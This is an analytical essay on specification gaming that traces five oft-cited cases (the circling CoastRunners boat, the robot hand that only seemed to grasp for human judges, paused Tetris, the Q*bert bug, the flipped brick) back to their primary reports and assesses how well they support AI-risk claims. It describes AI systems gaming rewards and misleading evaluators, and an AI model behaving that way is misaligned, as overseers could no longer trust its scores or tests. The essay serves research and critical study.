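# How arguments about AI risk reuse a few examples of specification gaming

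## What is specification gaming, and which examples does everyone cite?

Specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome. The term comes from artificial intelligence (AI) research, where designers often train a system by scoring its behaviour, and the system sometimes gets a high score in a way nobody wanted. Writers who warn about advanced AI often cite such incidents, and they tend to pick the same few, including a boat in a racing game that went round in circles collecting points and a robot hand that only appeared to hold an object.

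### From a wish to a number

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour, explains reinforcement learning with a household robot. The robot learns by trying things rather than by having each movement programmed. A rule called the reward function gives it positive numbers when a mug gets closer to the sink and negative numbers when the mug breaks. Training then shifts the robot's policy, the rule by which it picks an action in any given situation, towards actions that led to higher totals.

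Training maximises the total over a whole stretch of behaviour, which researchers commonly write as

J = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and E is the average over the possible random outcomes. The designer's wishes can affect J only through r, so if r doesn't depend on whether the mug ends up in the right cupboard, J doesn't either.

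Suppose the designer wants the robot to put everything in its proper place. That is hard to check automatically, but a camera can easily count the objects lying about, so the designer gives the robot a point for each object that disappears from view. This score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the designer wants. If carrying a toy to its shelf takes a minute and shoving it under the sofa takes five seconds, then ten minutes in a room full of toys earns the robot 10 points for tidying or 120 for shoving. Training that works well will therefore teach the robot to shove toys under the sofa. The robot does this without misunderstanding its instructions, since it was only ever told to earn points.

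Designers accept proxies because the real goal often gives them nothing to train on. Dharna and colleagues describe the case of NetHack, a dungeon game that a player wins by fetching an amulet from the bottom and climbing back out. Agents (the usual word for systems that act in an environment) win so rarely that they would learn nothing from a reward for winning alone. Researchers commonly train them on the game's score instead, and in a 2021 competition many high-scoring agents stayed in the early levels killing monsters. Other goals, such as a suitably polite tone, come up all the time but are hard to define exactly. Developers of the large language models behind today's chatbots face the same difficulty. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a summary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Rogero (2026) lists some of the proxies they use: user ratings for helpful conversation,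 benchmark scores for competence, and passing unit tests (small automatic checks on a program) for working code.

### What counts as gaming

The usual definition of specification gaming comes from *Specification gaming*, a 2020 post by Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind. They compare it to a pupil who copies a classmate's homework and gets the marks without learning anything. As the comparison suggests, the definition does not require a reward function, or even a machine. Reward hacking is the narrower term, for specification gaming by a system trained on a reward. Many authors use the two terms interchangeably and some use them inconsistently, so counts of papers by keyword are likely to be unreliable. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025), for example, first treats them as two names for one phenomenon and then lists specification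 gaming as one of six categories of reward hacking.

Researchers also disagree somewhat about where the flaw has to be. Dharna and colleagues distinguish agents that exploit a badly chosen reward from agents that exploit a flaw in their environment, such as a bug in a physics simulator. Krakovna and colleagues put both under "task specification", which for them includes the choice of training environment. Exploiting a software bug counts as specification gaming only under this broader usage.

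Calling a behavior specification gaming requires knowing what the designer intended. In 2016 DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that broke with human convention and turned out to be brilliant. Nobody had planned that move or the notorious hacks. Krakovna and colleagues put both on one spectrum, and concede that they have no objective way to tell the desirable surprises from the undesirable ones.

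A mathematical definition exists as well. Write J_proxy(π) for the total that a policy π can expect under the proxy, and J_true(π) for the total it would get under a reward function that captured what the designer really wants. Skalse and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and characterizing reward gaming*, call a proxy unhackable if raising the first can never lower the second. It is hackable, then, if some pair of policies π and π′ exists with

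J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π).

The household robot's reward is hackable because switching from patient tidying (π) to shoving toys under the sofa (π′) raises the proxy reward while lowering the true one. Skalse and colleagues show that if all stochastic policies are allowed, meaning those that may choose actions partly at random, a proxy and a true reward can be unhackable only when one of them is constant, so that it scores every policy the same. The result establishes that a harmful switch exists somewhere among all possible policies, but leaves open whether training would find it. With a finite set of policies, useful unhackable pairs do exist.

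### The stock examples

A canonical case is one of the few specification gaming stories that recur across many works. Five of them matter most here.

- In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described a boat in the game CoastRunners that circled a lagoon, hitting the same targets again and again, instead of finishing the race.
- OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), on joint work with DeepMind, included a simulated robot hand that learned from human judgements of video clips and placed itself between the camera and an object, so that it only appeared to grasp it.
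- A program that searched for promising button presses in old Nintendo games paused Tetris just before the next piece would have ended the game, and left it paused.
- Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, reported an agent in the Atari game Q*bert that set off a bug and collected close to a million points.
- Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, mentioned a simulated arm that was supposed to stack one Lego brick on another and flipped the brick over instead.

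A case's primary report is the first published account by the people who observed it. Any later description is a retelling, even when the same people wrote it. New retellings keep appearing. Skalse and colleagues begin their theory paper with the boat. Dharna and colleagues also open their chapter on gamed rewards with it, and describe the hand two anecdotes later. MIRI's full report, *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), gives the boat and the hand as early examples before moving on to far more capable systems.

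### The argument behind the stories

People usually tell these stories to support an argument about AI risk. The argument starts from the everyday difficulty of saying what one wants. Clark and Amodei wrote that it is often difficult or infeasible to capture exactly what an agent should do, so designers fall back on "imperfect but easily measured proxies". They added that this often works well.

Training favours whatever behaviour scores highest, whether it does the task as intended or exploits a flaw in the objective. But a system learns to exploit a flaw only if it can reach it and doing so raises its score, so one cannot tell from the reward function alone whether a system will game it. Dharna and colleagues, for example, think the boat would probably not have learned to circle if the track had had no lagoon or if the targets had been placed somewhat differently.

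Krakovna and colleagues reason that a very good algorithm may find an intricate solution that a poorer one would miss, so a slight mistake in the objective that is harmless with a weak system becomes harmful with a strong one. This has some experimental support. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) reports that Pan and colleagues (2022) found that more capable agents got higher proxy rewards and lower true rewards, with a sharp drop in true reward past a certain level of capability. But "more capable optimisers find more flaws" can mean that they find subtler flaws or that they game more often, and one can happen without the other. MIRI observes more sophisticated hacking as systems improve, but calls the results on frequency mixed.

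The last step extends the argument from games to safety. A penalty for causing harm, an approval score from human raters and a pass mark on a pre-release test are all numbers that stand in for something their designers care about. If strong optimisers find the flaws in objectives, they may also find the flaws in safeguards that take the form of objectives. The robot hand is a better example for this step than the boat, because OpenAI used human judges specifically to avoid the mistakes people make when they write reward functions by hand. Gaming is already a practical concern in tests of AI systems. NIST, the US standards institute, warns that the scoring functions in AI evaluations must capture the evaluator's intent and resist gaming by the model under test, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls loophole-finding in evaluations a leading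 concern among the people who build them.

One reply is that designers can close the loophole, as OpenAI did with the robot hand by adding visual cues that helped the judges estimate depth. Another is that simulator bugs are peculiar to simulators. Krakovna and colleagues answer that the bug matters less than the false assumption behind it, which usually concerns a detail the designer never thought of. Their example is a traffic-control system whose designers assume that the road network's software has no security holes. Much of the disagreement is about whether people will notice the gaming in time and whether repairs can keep up with the systems. A boat that drives in circles while on fire is easy to notice, so we can learn little from it about failures that look like success.

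### Three jobs for one example

A writer can bring up the boat for quite different purposes, and the purpose decides how good the evidence has to be.

Sometimes the boat only illustrates an idea, and a fictional example would work just as well. The household robot above is one such example. Krakovna and colleagues also mention another, the myth of King Midas, whose touch turned even his food to gold. Skalse and colleagues mention the boat in their opening sentence, but none of their theorems depend on it.

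A writer may also want to prove that something can happen. One good observation is enough, provided the event is real and the account of it is correct in the respects that matter. If one learning system has gamed human judges, then learning systems can game them. But the observation proves nothing beyond what the experiment showed. Chrabaszcz and colleagues note that the network that exploited the Q*bert bug got a low score in 22 of 30 evaluation runs, so even that agent did not do so reliably.

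The third job is to support a claim about how general or dangerous the behaviour is, and a single story is nearly useless for this. Such a claim needs a measured rate (the share of runs or tasks in which gaming occurred, with the total number examined stated) and some assurance that the test measured the right thing under conditions that resemble real use. The standard can be strict. A 2025 study by Bondarenko and colleagues found specification gaming in reasoning models (language models that work through a problem before they answer), but *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) grades it as only "Weakly plausible" evidence, citing questionable prompts, too little variation among them and an imprecise definition of the behaviour.

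Collections of examples don't fit neatly into either the second job or the third. Krakovna and colleagues had gathered around 60 cases by 2020 and took the list to demonstrate the magnitude of the problem. Dharna and colleagues present 26 anecdotes and conclude that unexpected behaviour is commonplace in modern AI. They may well be right, but people who collect surprising cases don't count the uneventful runs, so a longer list shows more ways things can go wrong without showing how often they do. The same caution applies to *Misalignment Bounty* (Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues, 2025), which describes a contest that offered prizes for "credible, compelling examples" of AI misbehaviour to raise awareness. The contest rewarded nine of 295 submissions, a ratio that doesn't measure how often AI systems misbehave.

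Examples also come to serve different purposes as people repeat them. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes this process in the neighbouring field of AI "scheming" research, which studies systems that covertly pursue their own goals. Researchers there often attach proper caveats to an anecdote, but later authors cite it as stronger evidence than the methods warrant. The paper compares this to attempts to teach language to apes, where enthusiastic experimenters with a great deal of data found it easy to pick out the impressive moments. This can happen even if the wording stays the same, because readers can take "systems have been known to do this" to describe a possibility in one text and a tendency in the next.

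The number of texts that warn of specification gaming doesn't show how many independent cases they contain. A case is independent if it comes from its own experiment and neither repeats nor derives from an earlier case. A hundred texts that all cite one experiment with one boat contain one independent case, while a hundred texts that each report a separate experiment, by different teams on different systems, contain a hundred. Which of these does the literature on AI risk resemble?

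## What do the original reports show?

Counting the independent cases behind the warnings requires going back to the primary reports. For the five canonical cases, these are two company blog posts, two research papers and a contribution to a humorous conference. Readers can check far more in some of these than in others.

### The boat in the lagoon

On 21 December 2016, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described on OpenAI's website a failure in one of the company's own experiments. The game was CoastRunners, a boat race played in a web browser, although Broadview Press' *Case Study* (2025) calls it an Atari game. Most human players think the aim is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points only for hitting targets along the course. The researchers assumed that the score would still reflect how well a player raced, so they included CoastRunners in an internal benchmark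 for comparing reinforcement learning systems on racing games.

The agent played through a platform that OpenAI had released sixteen days earlier. According to *Universe* (2016), an agent on this platform sees the pixels of the screen and acts by pressing virtual keys and moving a virtual mouse. Browser games store their scores in memory in too many different ways for one program to find them, so OpenAI built a neural network that reads the score off the screen and passes it to the agent. Clark and Amodei don't confirm that CoastRunners worked like this, but if it did, the agent learned to maximise a reading of the score on the display.

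The trained agent circled in an isolated lagoon, timing each pass to hit three targets just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the track. OpenAI reported that the agent scored more points than anyone could by completing the course in the normal way, and 20 percent more on average than human players. The first comparison is more informative because it shows that the fault was in the scoring rule, which rewarded circling more than even a flawless race. The 20 percent figure is harder to interpret without knowing how many people played, how good they were, and whether they were trying to win the race or collect points.

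The post leaves out many details of the experiment. Clark and Amodei call the system a reinforcement learning agent but don't name the algorithm. (OpenAI did publish a starter agent for the platform that used an algorithm called A3C, but nothing connects it to the boat.) They also don't say how many training runs there were, how long training lasted, or how many of the trained agents ended up in the lagoon. The phrase "on average" suggests that they scored more than one game, but they don't say how many. So a reader can't tell whether this set-up produced circling nearly always or only once. There is little doubt that it did happen, since Krakovna and colleagues reproduce a clip from the post in which the boat goes round collecting targets.

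A web search found no independent replication, and repeating the experiment has become difficult. According to a notice in the code repository, OpenAI has deprecated the *Universe* platform in favour of *Gym Retro*. *Gym Retro* runs classic video games through emulators, so it is unlikely to suit a browser game, and OpenAI archived its repository too on 29 May 2026. The old code is still available, and with effort someone could perhaps get it running with the Python versions of the time, but they would have to guess the algorithm and all its settings. They also couldn't expect an exact match, because games on the platform run in real time and the delay before each key press takes effect varies.

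### Why circling pays

OpenAI didn't publish the points that a lap or a target was worth, but invented numbers are enough to show how circling can win. Suppose that a lap takes 90 seconds and earns 30 points from targets along the course, while circling in the lagoon earns 3 points every 6 seconds. In the time of one lap the circling boat collects

3 × (90 ÷ 6) = 45 points,

so a system that maximises points should circle. The obvious repair is a bonus B for crossing the finishing line. Racing then earns 30 + B, which beats 45 only if B is more than 15.

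That threshold assumes that play stops after 90 seconds. If the boat has 600 seconds, and crossing the line ends the game, circling to the end earns 3 × (600 ÷ 6) = 300 points while racing still earns 30 + B. The bonus now has to exceed 270, which is eighteen times the earlier threshold, even though the course, the targets and the boat are unchanged.

Even a bonus of 1,000 points would not produce a proper race, because the boat would get the same bonus for finishing late. Ignoring the time it takes to get in and out of the lagoon, the boat could circle for 510 seconds, collect 255 points, and then drive its lap in the last 90 seconds, for a total of 285 + B. That is 255 points more than it would get by racing straight away, however large B is. One fix is to deduct points for every second before the boat finishes. The deduction has to be more than the half point per second that circling earns.

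Discounting later rewards by the factor γ can do the same job. If γ is 0.99 per second and the 30 points of the lap arrive at an even rate, then at the start of the game the lap is worth about 19.4 points and circling to the end about 48.2. A bonus that is 90 seconds away counts for about 0.405 of its face value. The bonus therefore has to exceed

(48.2 − 19.4) ÷ 0.405 ≈ 71 points,

and above roughly that level racing at once also beats circling first and racing later.

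The bonus needed to fix a boat like OpenAI's depends on how long a game lasts, whether finishing ends it, and the discount factor, which the designer may have chosen for other reasons. Rewarding the boat for winning is sound advice, but if the designer doesn't calculate how large the bonus must be, the boat may still stay in the lagoon. Clark and Amodei don't report any of these three details, so nobody can calculate the bonus for the real case.

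OpenAI's "Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild" proposes letting the agent imitate human players, most of whom try to finish the race, or inferring a common-sense reward function from many similar games. It also suggests that a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the agent from going in circles. It reports no test of these ideas on CoastRunners. Six months later, OpenAI published a method for learning from human feedback, which produced the next famous failure.

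### The hand in front of the camera

The robot hand appears in a post that Amodei, Paul Christiano and Alex Ray wrote for OpenAI, dated 13 June 2017. Most of the post is about successes, such as a simulated robot that learned to do backflips from about 900 human judgements. Under the heading "Challenges", they warn that in some domains agents can learn policies that trick the people evaluating them. Their only example, described in one sentence, is the hand that got between the camera and the object. After an animation, they add a sentence saying that they fixed the problem with thick white lines as visual cues for depth.

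That is the entire primary report. The authors don't say how many hands they trained, how many hovered in front of the object, how many judgements the evaluators had made by then, or how well the hand grasped things after the repair. It also isn't clear whether they recorded the animation before or after the repair had taken effect, because they point to the white lines in the same clip that they use to illustrate the trick.

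*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes at least the general method in full. It uses two neural networks, the agent's policy and a reward model that estimates from human judgements how much reward each moment of behaviour deserves. A person watches two clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one, declares a tie, or says that the two can't be compared. The reward model adjusts its estimates to fit these choices, and reinforcement learning trains the policy to earn as much of the estimated reward as it can. These steps run at the same time, so the clips show the agent's recent behaviour as it learns.

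The link between choices and rewards is a formula. Write σ¹ and σ² for the two clips, o and a for what the agent observes and does at each step t, and r̂ for the estimated reward. The predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip is

P̂[σ¹ ≻ σ²] = exp Σₜ r̂(o¹ₜ, a¹ₜ) ÷ (exp Σₜ r̂(o¹ₜ, a¹ₜ) + exp Σₜ r̂(o²ₜ, a²ₜ)).

The formula adds up the estimated rewards in each clip and compares the exponentials of the two totals. If the totals are 2 and 1, it predicts that people will choose the first clip about 73 percent of the time. If the totals are equal, it predicts that they will choose each clip half the time. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo system in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Conversely, if people prefer one clip with probability p, the totals that best fit their choices differ by ln(p ÷ (1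 − p)).

Nobody seems to have published the data behind the robot hand, so what follows is a reconstruction, again with invented numbers, of how the method could have produced it. Imagine that the evaluators see clips of the hand holding the ball, clips of the hand hovering between the camera and the ball, and clips of the hand some way off to the side. From where the camera stands, holding and hovering look alike. The evaluators prefer either of them to the distant hand nine times out of ten, and when they have to choose between holding and hovering they might as well toss a coin. The totals that fit these choices are

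- holding minus distant: ln(0.9 ÷ 0.1) ≈ 2.2
- hovering minus distant: ln(0.9 ÷ 0.1) ≈ 2.2
- holding minus hovering: ln(0.5 ÷ 0.5) = 0.

The reward model thus learns to give hovering the same reward as holding. Hovering only requires the hand to move to the right place, whereas holding also requires it to close its fingers round an object without knocking it away. Training is likely to find hovering first, and the policy then gets no extra reward for a real grasp. This explanation doesn't require the hand to have any notion of an audience. The white lines work because they let evaluators see the gap, which changes their choices. If evaluators then prefer holding to hovering nine times out of ten, hovering earns 2.2 less reward than holding.

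Whether a grasp and a hover literally "look alike" to the reward model depends on its input. In their Atari experiments, Christiano and colleagues gave it the screen image, so two states that produced identical images had to get identical rewards. In their robotics experiments, they gave it numerical features of the simulation instead. With those features, a reward model could in principle tell a grasp from a hover, and would reward them equally only if the evaluators' choices had trained it to, which would require enough examples of hovering. OpenAI doesn't say which kind of input it used for the hand. With either one, the error comes from evaluators who were looking at a flat picture.

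The method's designers allowed for human error by assuming a 10 percent chance that a person answers at random. That is a sensible way to treat accidental errors, which go in both directions. But a misleading camera angle biases every evaluator in the same direction, so more judgements from that angle would only have reinforced the reward model's error.

### What the 2017 paper contains instead

When Krakovna and colleagues retold the story of the robot hand in 2020, they cited the paper by Christiano and colleagues as the source of the animation, but the hand does not appear in that paper. The paper covers eight simulated robotics tasks, and its appendix reprints the instructions given to the people who judged the clips, which leave little doubt about what each task involved. The hopper, walker, swimmer and cheetah have to travel to the right, and the ant has to do the same while staying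 upright. Two other tasks involve balancing a single or a double pendulum. The task closest to grasping is the reacher, in which an arm has to bring a green dot on itself close to a red dot, but there is no object to grasp. The team also taught agents three new behaviours, none of which involves a hand: backflips, running on one leg, and keeping level with other cars in the racing game Enduro. The blog post is therefore the primary report of the robot hand, and the paper can support only the general method.

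The paper does report a related failure in the table-tennis game Pong. Christiano and colleagues removed parts of their method one at a time to see which mattered. In one variant, they collected all the comparisons at the beginning of training. The reward model then captured only part of what the game rewards, and the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any. This led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots over and over.

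This failure resembles the hand's, but its cause is almost the opposite. For these trials the team replaced the human judges with a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true score, so the labels were correct. But the labeled clips came from early in training, when the agent was unskilled, so the reward model had no examples of the competent, defensive play that appeared later. Comparing newer clips would fix that, and Christiano and colleagues concluded that people need to give feedback throughout training. If the reconstruction above is right, this would have done little for the hand, because its evaluators could have watched every new clip and still approved.

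The Pong case is also better documented. The paper specifies the networks, the settings and the number of labels, and the published curves average three runs. But it reports only that the behavior occurred "sometimes", without giving a rate.

### Tetris on pause

The oldest of the five cases predates the boat example by more than three years. *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (Murphy, 2013) describes a program that plays games for the Nintendo Entertainment System, a 1980s console. Murphy presented the work on 1 April at SIGBOVIK, a conference for computer science jokes, and assured the audience that it was "100% real".

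Murphy's program, which isn't a reinforcement learning system, begins with a short recording of a person playing. It searches the console's 2,048 bytes of working memory for sets of bytes that tend to go up as the person plays, on the theory that winning usually means something increases, such as the score, the level or Mario's position on the screen. It compares the values in each set in lexicographic order, the way a dictionary orders words, so reaching world 2, level 1 counts as progress from world 1, level 4 even though the level number has dropped. The program then uses an emulator to try many possible sequences of button presses, see what each one does to the memory, and go back to continue with the one that looks best.

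Murphy judged that his program placed Tetris pieces worse than random. He suspected that the few points the game gives for placing a piece made quick, careless stacking count as progress. The program never completed a line, and it made its famous pause when the pile had reached the top.

Two details in the report help explain why the program paused Tetris. First, the program builds its play from sequences of button presses in the human recording, which include Start, the pause button, because a person has to press it to get through the opening menus. Second, Murphy remarks in discussing another game, Bubble Bobble, that a paused state probably looks like modest progress, because some bytes, such as the one that tracks the position in the music, keep advancing. In that game, the program paused on its last life for about a thousand frames until a promising continuation happened to come up,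 then resumed play and killed three monsters. In Tetris, the pile was at the top of the screen, so there was presumably no promising continuation to find.

The pause counts as specification gaming but not as reward hacking, because the program doesn't learn a policy from a reward. This limits the example's use in arguments about training. But the example also shows that a flawed objective can cause unintended behavior in a plain search procedure, which arguably makes the underlying problem more general.

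Murphy's paper is a joke, but its documentation is excellent. He published the source code and videos. He tuned the settings on Super Mario Bros., then ran the program for the first time on each of the other games. He reports on all seven games he tried, so he didn't select the funniest results from a larger set. He describes the program pausing to escape trouble in two of the seven, but a single run per game is very little evidence of how often this happens.

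### A bug in Q*bert

Chrabaszcz and colleagues came across the Q*bert bug while comparing training algorithms. In each round, their method, an evolution strategy, makes 798 noisy copies of a neural network and lets every copy play the game. It then averages the 50 best scorers, with more weight on the better ones, to get the network for the next round. The researchers ran this three times on each of eight Atari games, using 400 processors for ten hours per run.

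In Q*bert, the player hops around a pyramid and changes the colour of its blocks. One network completed the first level and then began jumping from block to block, seemingly at random. The game did not advance to the next level, the blocks started to blink, and the score rose rapidly. The researchers say they don't know why. The final score of nearly a million presumably depends partly on their limit of 25,000 steps per game, since they describe it as the score for that limit.

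This is the only one of the five primary reports that gives a usable denominator: 22 of 30 test games ended in a low score. Those games differed only in their opening moments. The published scores also allow an estimate of how often training found the bug. After the full training time, the three runs averaged about 263,000, 16,700 and 5,100 points over 30 test games each. Eight scores of nearly a million and 22 low ones would give an average close to the first figure, while the other two averages are too low to include even one score of nearly a million. So it seems that one of the three training runs found the bug. The team also trained three networks with a competing evolution strategy, and the best of those averaged 12,775 points, which is also too low to include such a score.

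The same section of the paper describes another Q*bert strategy, one that doesn't exploit a bug. The agent waits for an enemy to come close, then jumps off the pyramid, and the enemy follows. The agent loses a life but gets enough points for killing the enemy to earn a new one, so it repeats this indefinitely without finishing the level. This is arguably the better of the two examples of a badly chosen objective, because the game works as programmed and the score fails to measure progress. It also closely resembles what the boat did.

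### Half a sentence about a brick

Popov and colleagues gave their simulated arm 7.5 seconds to pick up one Lego brick and press it onto another. As with NetHack, the arm learned nothing when rewarded only for final success, so they added smaller rewards for intermediate steps. In the published version, the arm receives 0.125 when its fingers are around the brick's position, 0.25 when the brick is at least 3 centimetres above the table, and 1 for a completed stack.

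The researchers came across the flipped brick while designing these rewards. They explain it in the last part of a sentence that lists three unexpected failures. The agent flipped the brick because the program calculated the grasping reward from the wrong reference point on it. A video shows examples. Krakovna and colleagues, who worked at the same company, later identified the point as the bottom face of the brick. Turning the brick upside down raises that face, even though the arm isn't holding anything.

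The same sentence describes another failure that is at least as instructive. Some agents picked up the brick but didn't stack it, because the reward for grasping would have stopped before the reward for stacking began. As with the boat, a steady reward for an intermediate step kept the agents from finishing the task.

Popov and colleagues trained ten agents for each condition in their main experiments, but they don't say how often any of the three failures occurred, and they don't print the faulty version of the reward. They had evidently fixed the problem by the time they published, since their trained policy stacked the bricks in 95.5 percent of 1,000 trials from random starting positions. The paper is mainly evidence that careful reward design can work, along with a warning that a small mistake may ruin the result.

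### The five records side by side

| Case | Primary report | Method described | Runs reported | Replication found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boat | Blog post by OpenAI, 2016 | "Reinforcement learning", no algorithm named | None | None in one web search |
| Robot hand | Blog post by OpenAI, 2017 | General method in a separate paper; no details of the grasping task | None | Unknown |
| Tetris | Humorous conference paper by Murphy, 2013 | In full, with source code | One | Unknown |
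| Q*bert | Research paper by Chrabaszcz and colleagues, 2018 | In full, with source code | Three training runs; 30 test games per trained network | Unknown |
| Block stacking | Research paper by Popov and colleagues, 2017 | Algorithm in full; faulty reward only in passing | None for the flipped brick | Unknown |

The last column is weak evidence about replications. The boat's entry rests on one search, which could easily have missed a replication, and "unknown" means that no search was done. It is easier to judge which results could be replicated. Anyone with enough computing power could rerun the Q*bert experiment or Murphy's program from the published code. For the flipped brick, they would have to reconstruct the faulty reward, which is not hard given the description of the bottom face. The boat and the hand would require guesses about nearly everything, so a failure to reproduce them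 might only mean that the guesses were wrong.

All five cases come with video or animation, which adequately supports the claim that specification gaming can happen. Only the Q*bert report supports any claim about how often it happens, and only for one game and one family of algorithms.

None of the five teams set out to study specification gaming. OpenAI was building a benchmark when it found the boat and presenting a training method when it described the hand. Murphy wanted a program that plays Nintendo games, Chrabaszcz and colleagues were testing an old algorithm against a new one, and Popov and colleagues hoped to make robots learn from less data. The odd behaviour was incidental to each project, so it is unsurprising that most of the reports lack a count.

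## Why did these examples spread?

Popov and colleagues described the flipped brick in half a sentence, and OpenAI described the robot hand in two, so neither example became famous through a prominent original report. People outside the original teams collected such cases, and later writers picked a few from the collections. The boat example depended less on these collections to spread.

### From company posts to a shared spreadsheet

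In December 2016, OpenAI devoted a post to the boat and included a video. For readers who wanted the theory, the post linked to a longer research paper on the same kind of problem. OpenAI's June 2017 post showed the hand in an animation. DeepMind, OpenAI's partner in that work, published its own account, *Learning through human feedback*.

People who wanted a cautionary tale about machine learning often told one about tanks. In a common version, the US Army trains a neural network to spot tanks in photographs. The network seems to do this perfectly, but then someone notices that all the tank pictures were taken on cloudy days and all the others on sunny ones, so it has only learned to recognise the weather. In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, Gwern Branwen describes searching for the story's origin for more than half a decade and finding only secondary sources that cited each other. The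 details also varied. In some versions the network tells American tanks from Russian ones, and in others it relies on the angle of the shadows or how the film was developed. *The New York Times* printed a version as late as October 2017.

Branwen concludes that the story probably never happened and that people should stop telling it, even as a useful fiction, and give real examples instead. The current version of the page lists some, including the boat and the robot hand. OpenAI's website had a video of the boat, so anyone who doubted that example could watch it.

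By early 2018, Catherine Olsson and Alex Irpan had each compiled a list of examples, and Lehman and colleagues had published a collection of anecdotes from research on digital evolution, in which programs improve designs by mutation and selection. On 2 April, *Specification gaming examples in AI* (Krakovna, 2018) announced a master list that merged the existing lists into a single spreadsheet, with a form for submitting more examples.

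By her later count, the list had 30 examples at launch, and people had since contributed 20 more. She estimated that her own work took about ten hours in total, because earlier compilers had already done the hard part of finding and summarising the cases. She put the entries into a common format, shortened some of the summaries, and decided whether each case was really specification gaming or just surprising.

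More people used the list than she had expected. She thought it helped that the list was fun, and noted that many people posted their favourite entries on Twitter. She also mentioned the standard format, the wide coverage, the regular updates and the sense of ownership contributors could feel. She concluded that outreach on AI safety is more likely to work if people enjoy it and find it easy to take part. This is her impression of her own project, and there was no less entertaining version of the list to compare it with, but she was well placed to see how people used it.

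One reader said that before the list existed, they often had to invent an example in the middle of a conversation about AI risk. The example might well be representative, but the reader couldn't be sure that anything like it had ever happened, which weakened the point. The list provided real cases with sources. Another reader, commenting under *Specification gaming examples in AI*, called such cases a valuable shortcut and a "proof of concept". New forum posts were still linking to the list in July 2026.

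The spreadsheet has a column for credits, so many of the entries can be traced. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a copy that someone else put online, has 62 entries and must date from 2021 or later because it includes a paper from that year. Twelve entries are credited to Lehman and colleagues, ten to Branwen, two to Olsson and two to Irpan. One of these is credited to both Branwen and Olsson, so the four earlier lists account for 25 entries, or about 40 percent.

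One of Irpan's two examples is the flipped brick, with a link to a February 2018 blog post. The remark about the brick was in the middle of a robotics paper and could easily have gone unnoticed. It seems to have reached the list only because Irpan picked it out.

The same copy may also explain why Krakovna and colleagues cited the wrong source for the robot hand. Its entry for the hand gives the title of the 2017 research paper but links to OpenAI's blog post.

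The list alone did not make the boat and the hand stand out, since people who browsed all of it evidently had different favourites. In November 2018 *How AI Agents Cheat*, a post on a general-interest blog, introduced readers to the spreadsheet. It quoted the entries on a neural network that classified mushrooms by exploiting the order of the pictures, simulated creatures that gave birth in order to eat their children, an agent that killed itself at the end of one level to avoid losing in the next, and a skin-cancer classifier that had learned to look for rulers. (The skin-cancer case is missing from the later copy of the spreadsheet, perhaps because Krakovna decided that it didn't fit the definition.) The post also mentioned the Tetris pause, but not the boat or the hand. Another reader's favourite was an agent that learned to make fireballs fizzle out in a simulated game.

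### Sixty cases become four

By April 2020 the list had grown to around 60 cases, and Krakovna and colleagues wrote their article about it for DeepMind's website. A collage at the end shows many of the cases, but only four get their own animation and explanation. The brick introduces the subject. The boat illustrates badly designed reward shaping (extra rewards given along the way to make a task easier to learn). The hand illustrates errors in human feedback, and a simulated walker that hooked its legs together and slid along the ground illustrates simulator bugs. The walker came from a 2019 Code Bullet video called *AI Learns to Walk*, not from a research paper.

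Choosing one example for each cause is a sensible way to write an explanatory article. It also gave later writers a much shorter list than the spreadsheet, with animations they could copy. When MIRI summarised the early history of reward hacking in September 2026, it used the boat, the hand and the walker, and cited the DeepMind article for all three instead of the original reports.

Many of the people involved knew each other. Jan Leike and Shane Legg worked on the human-feedback research that produced the hand, and both were among the 2020 article's nine authors. Leike and two other authors, Matthew Rahtz and Ramana Kumar, also have credits for seven entries in *Specification Gaming Examples*. A case could therefore go from an experiment to the list and then to a widely read article within a fairly small circle of colleagues. This isn't improper, since people naturally write about the work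 they know. But the hand's place in the article doesn't show that outsiders had independently judged it to be the best example.

In 2025, Broadview Press built a classroom case study around the boat example, with OpenAI's post as further reading. One discussion question is what the case can teach us about self-driving cars, robotics and the management of resources. This is a good seminar question, but students would need evidence from outside the case to answer it.

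The boat is also *Incident 65* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms from AI systems. It fits the database's standard form rather badly. The entry lists OpenAI as both the developer and the harmed party. A machine-generated classification puts the incident under AI systems that pursue their own goals in conflict with human ones, and gives the timing as "post-deployment", although the boat was part of an internal experiment. The entry's only source is OpenAI's post, but someone who found the boat in both the database and an article might take the entry for separate confirmation.

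### What makes a case easy to reuse

The cases that spread widely have several things in common. Most come with a short video. The intention is obvious, because everyone knows that a racing boat should finish the race and that a hand reaching for a ball should end up holding it. The failure is just as obvious, even to a viewer who doesn't know what a policy or a reward function is. A writer can also cite a known organisation or a published paper, which was never possible with the tank story.

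Several cases that spread less widely help to test this explanation. The 2017 research that produced the hand also produced a Pong agent that kept up endless rallies without trying to score. Both are on Krakovna's list and both have footage, but only the hand became a stock example. A long rally looks like good play to a viewer who doesn't know that the agent has stopped trying to win, and explaining the failure requires describing a reward model that learned from outdated clips.

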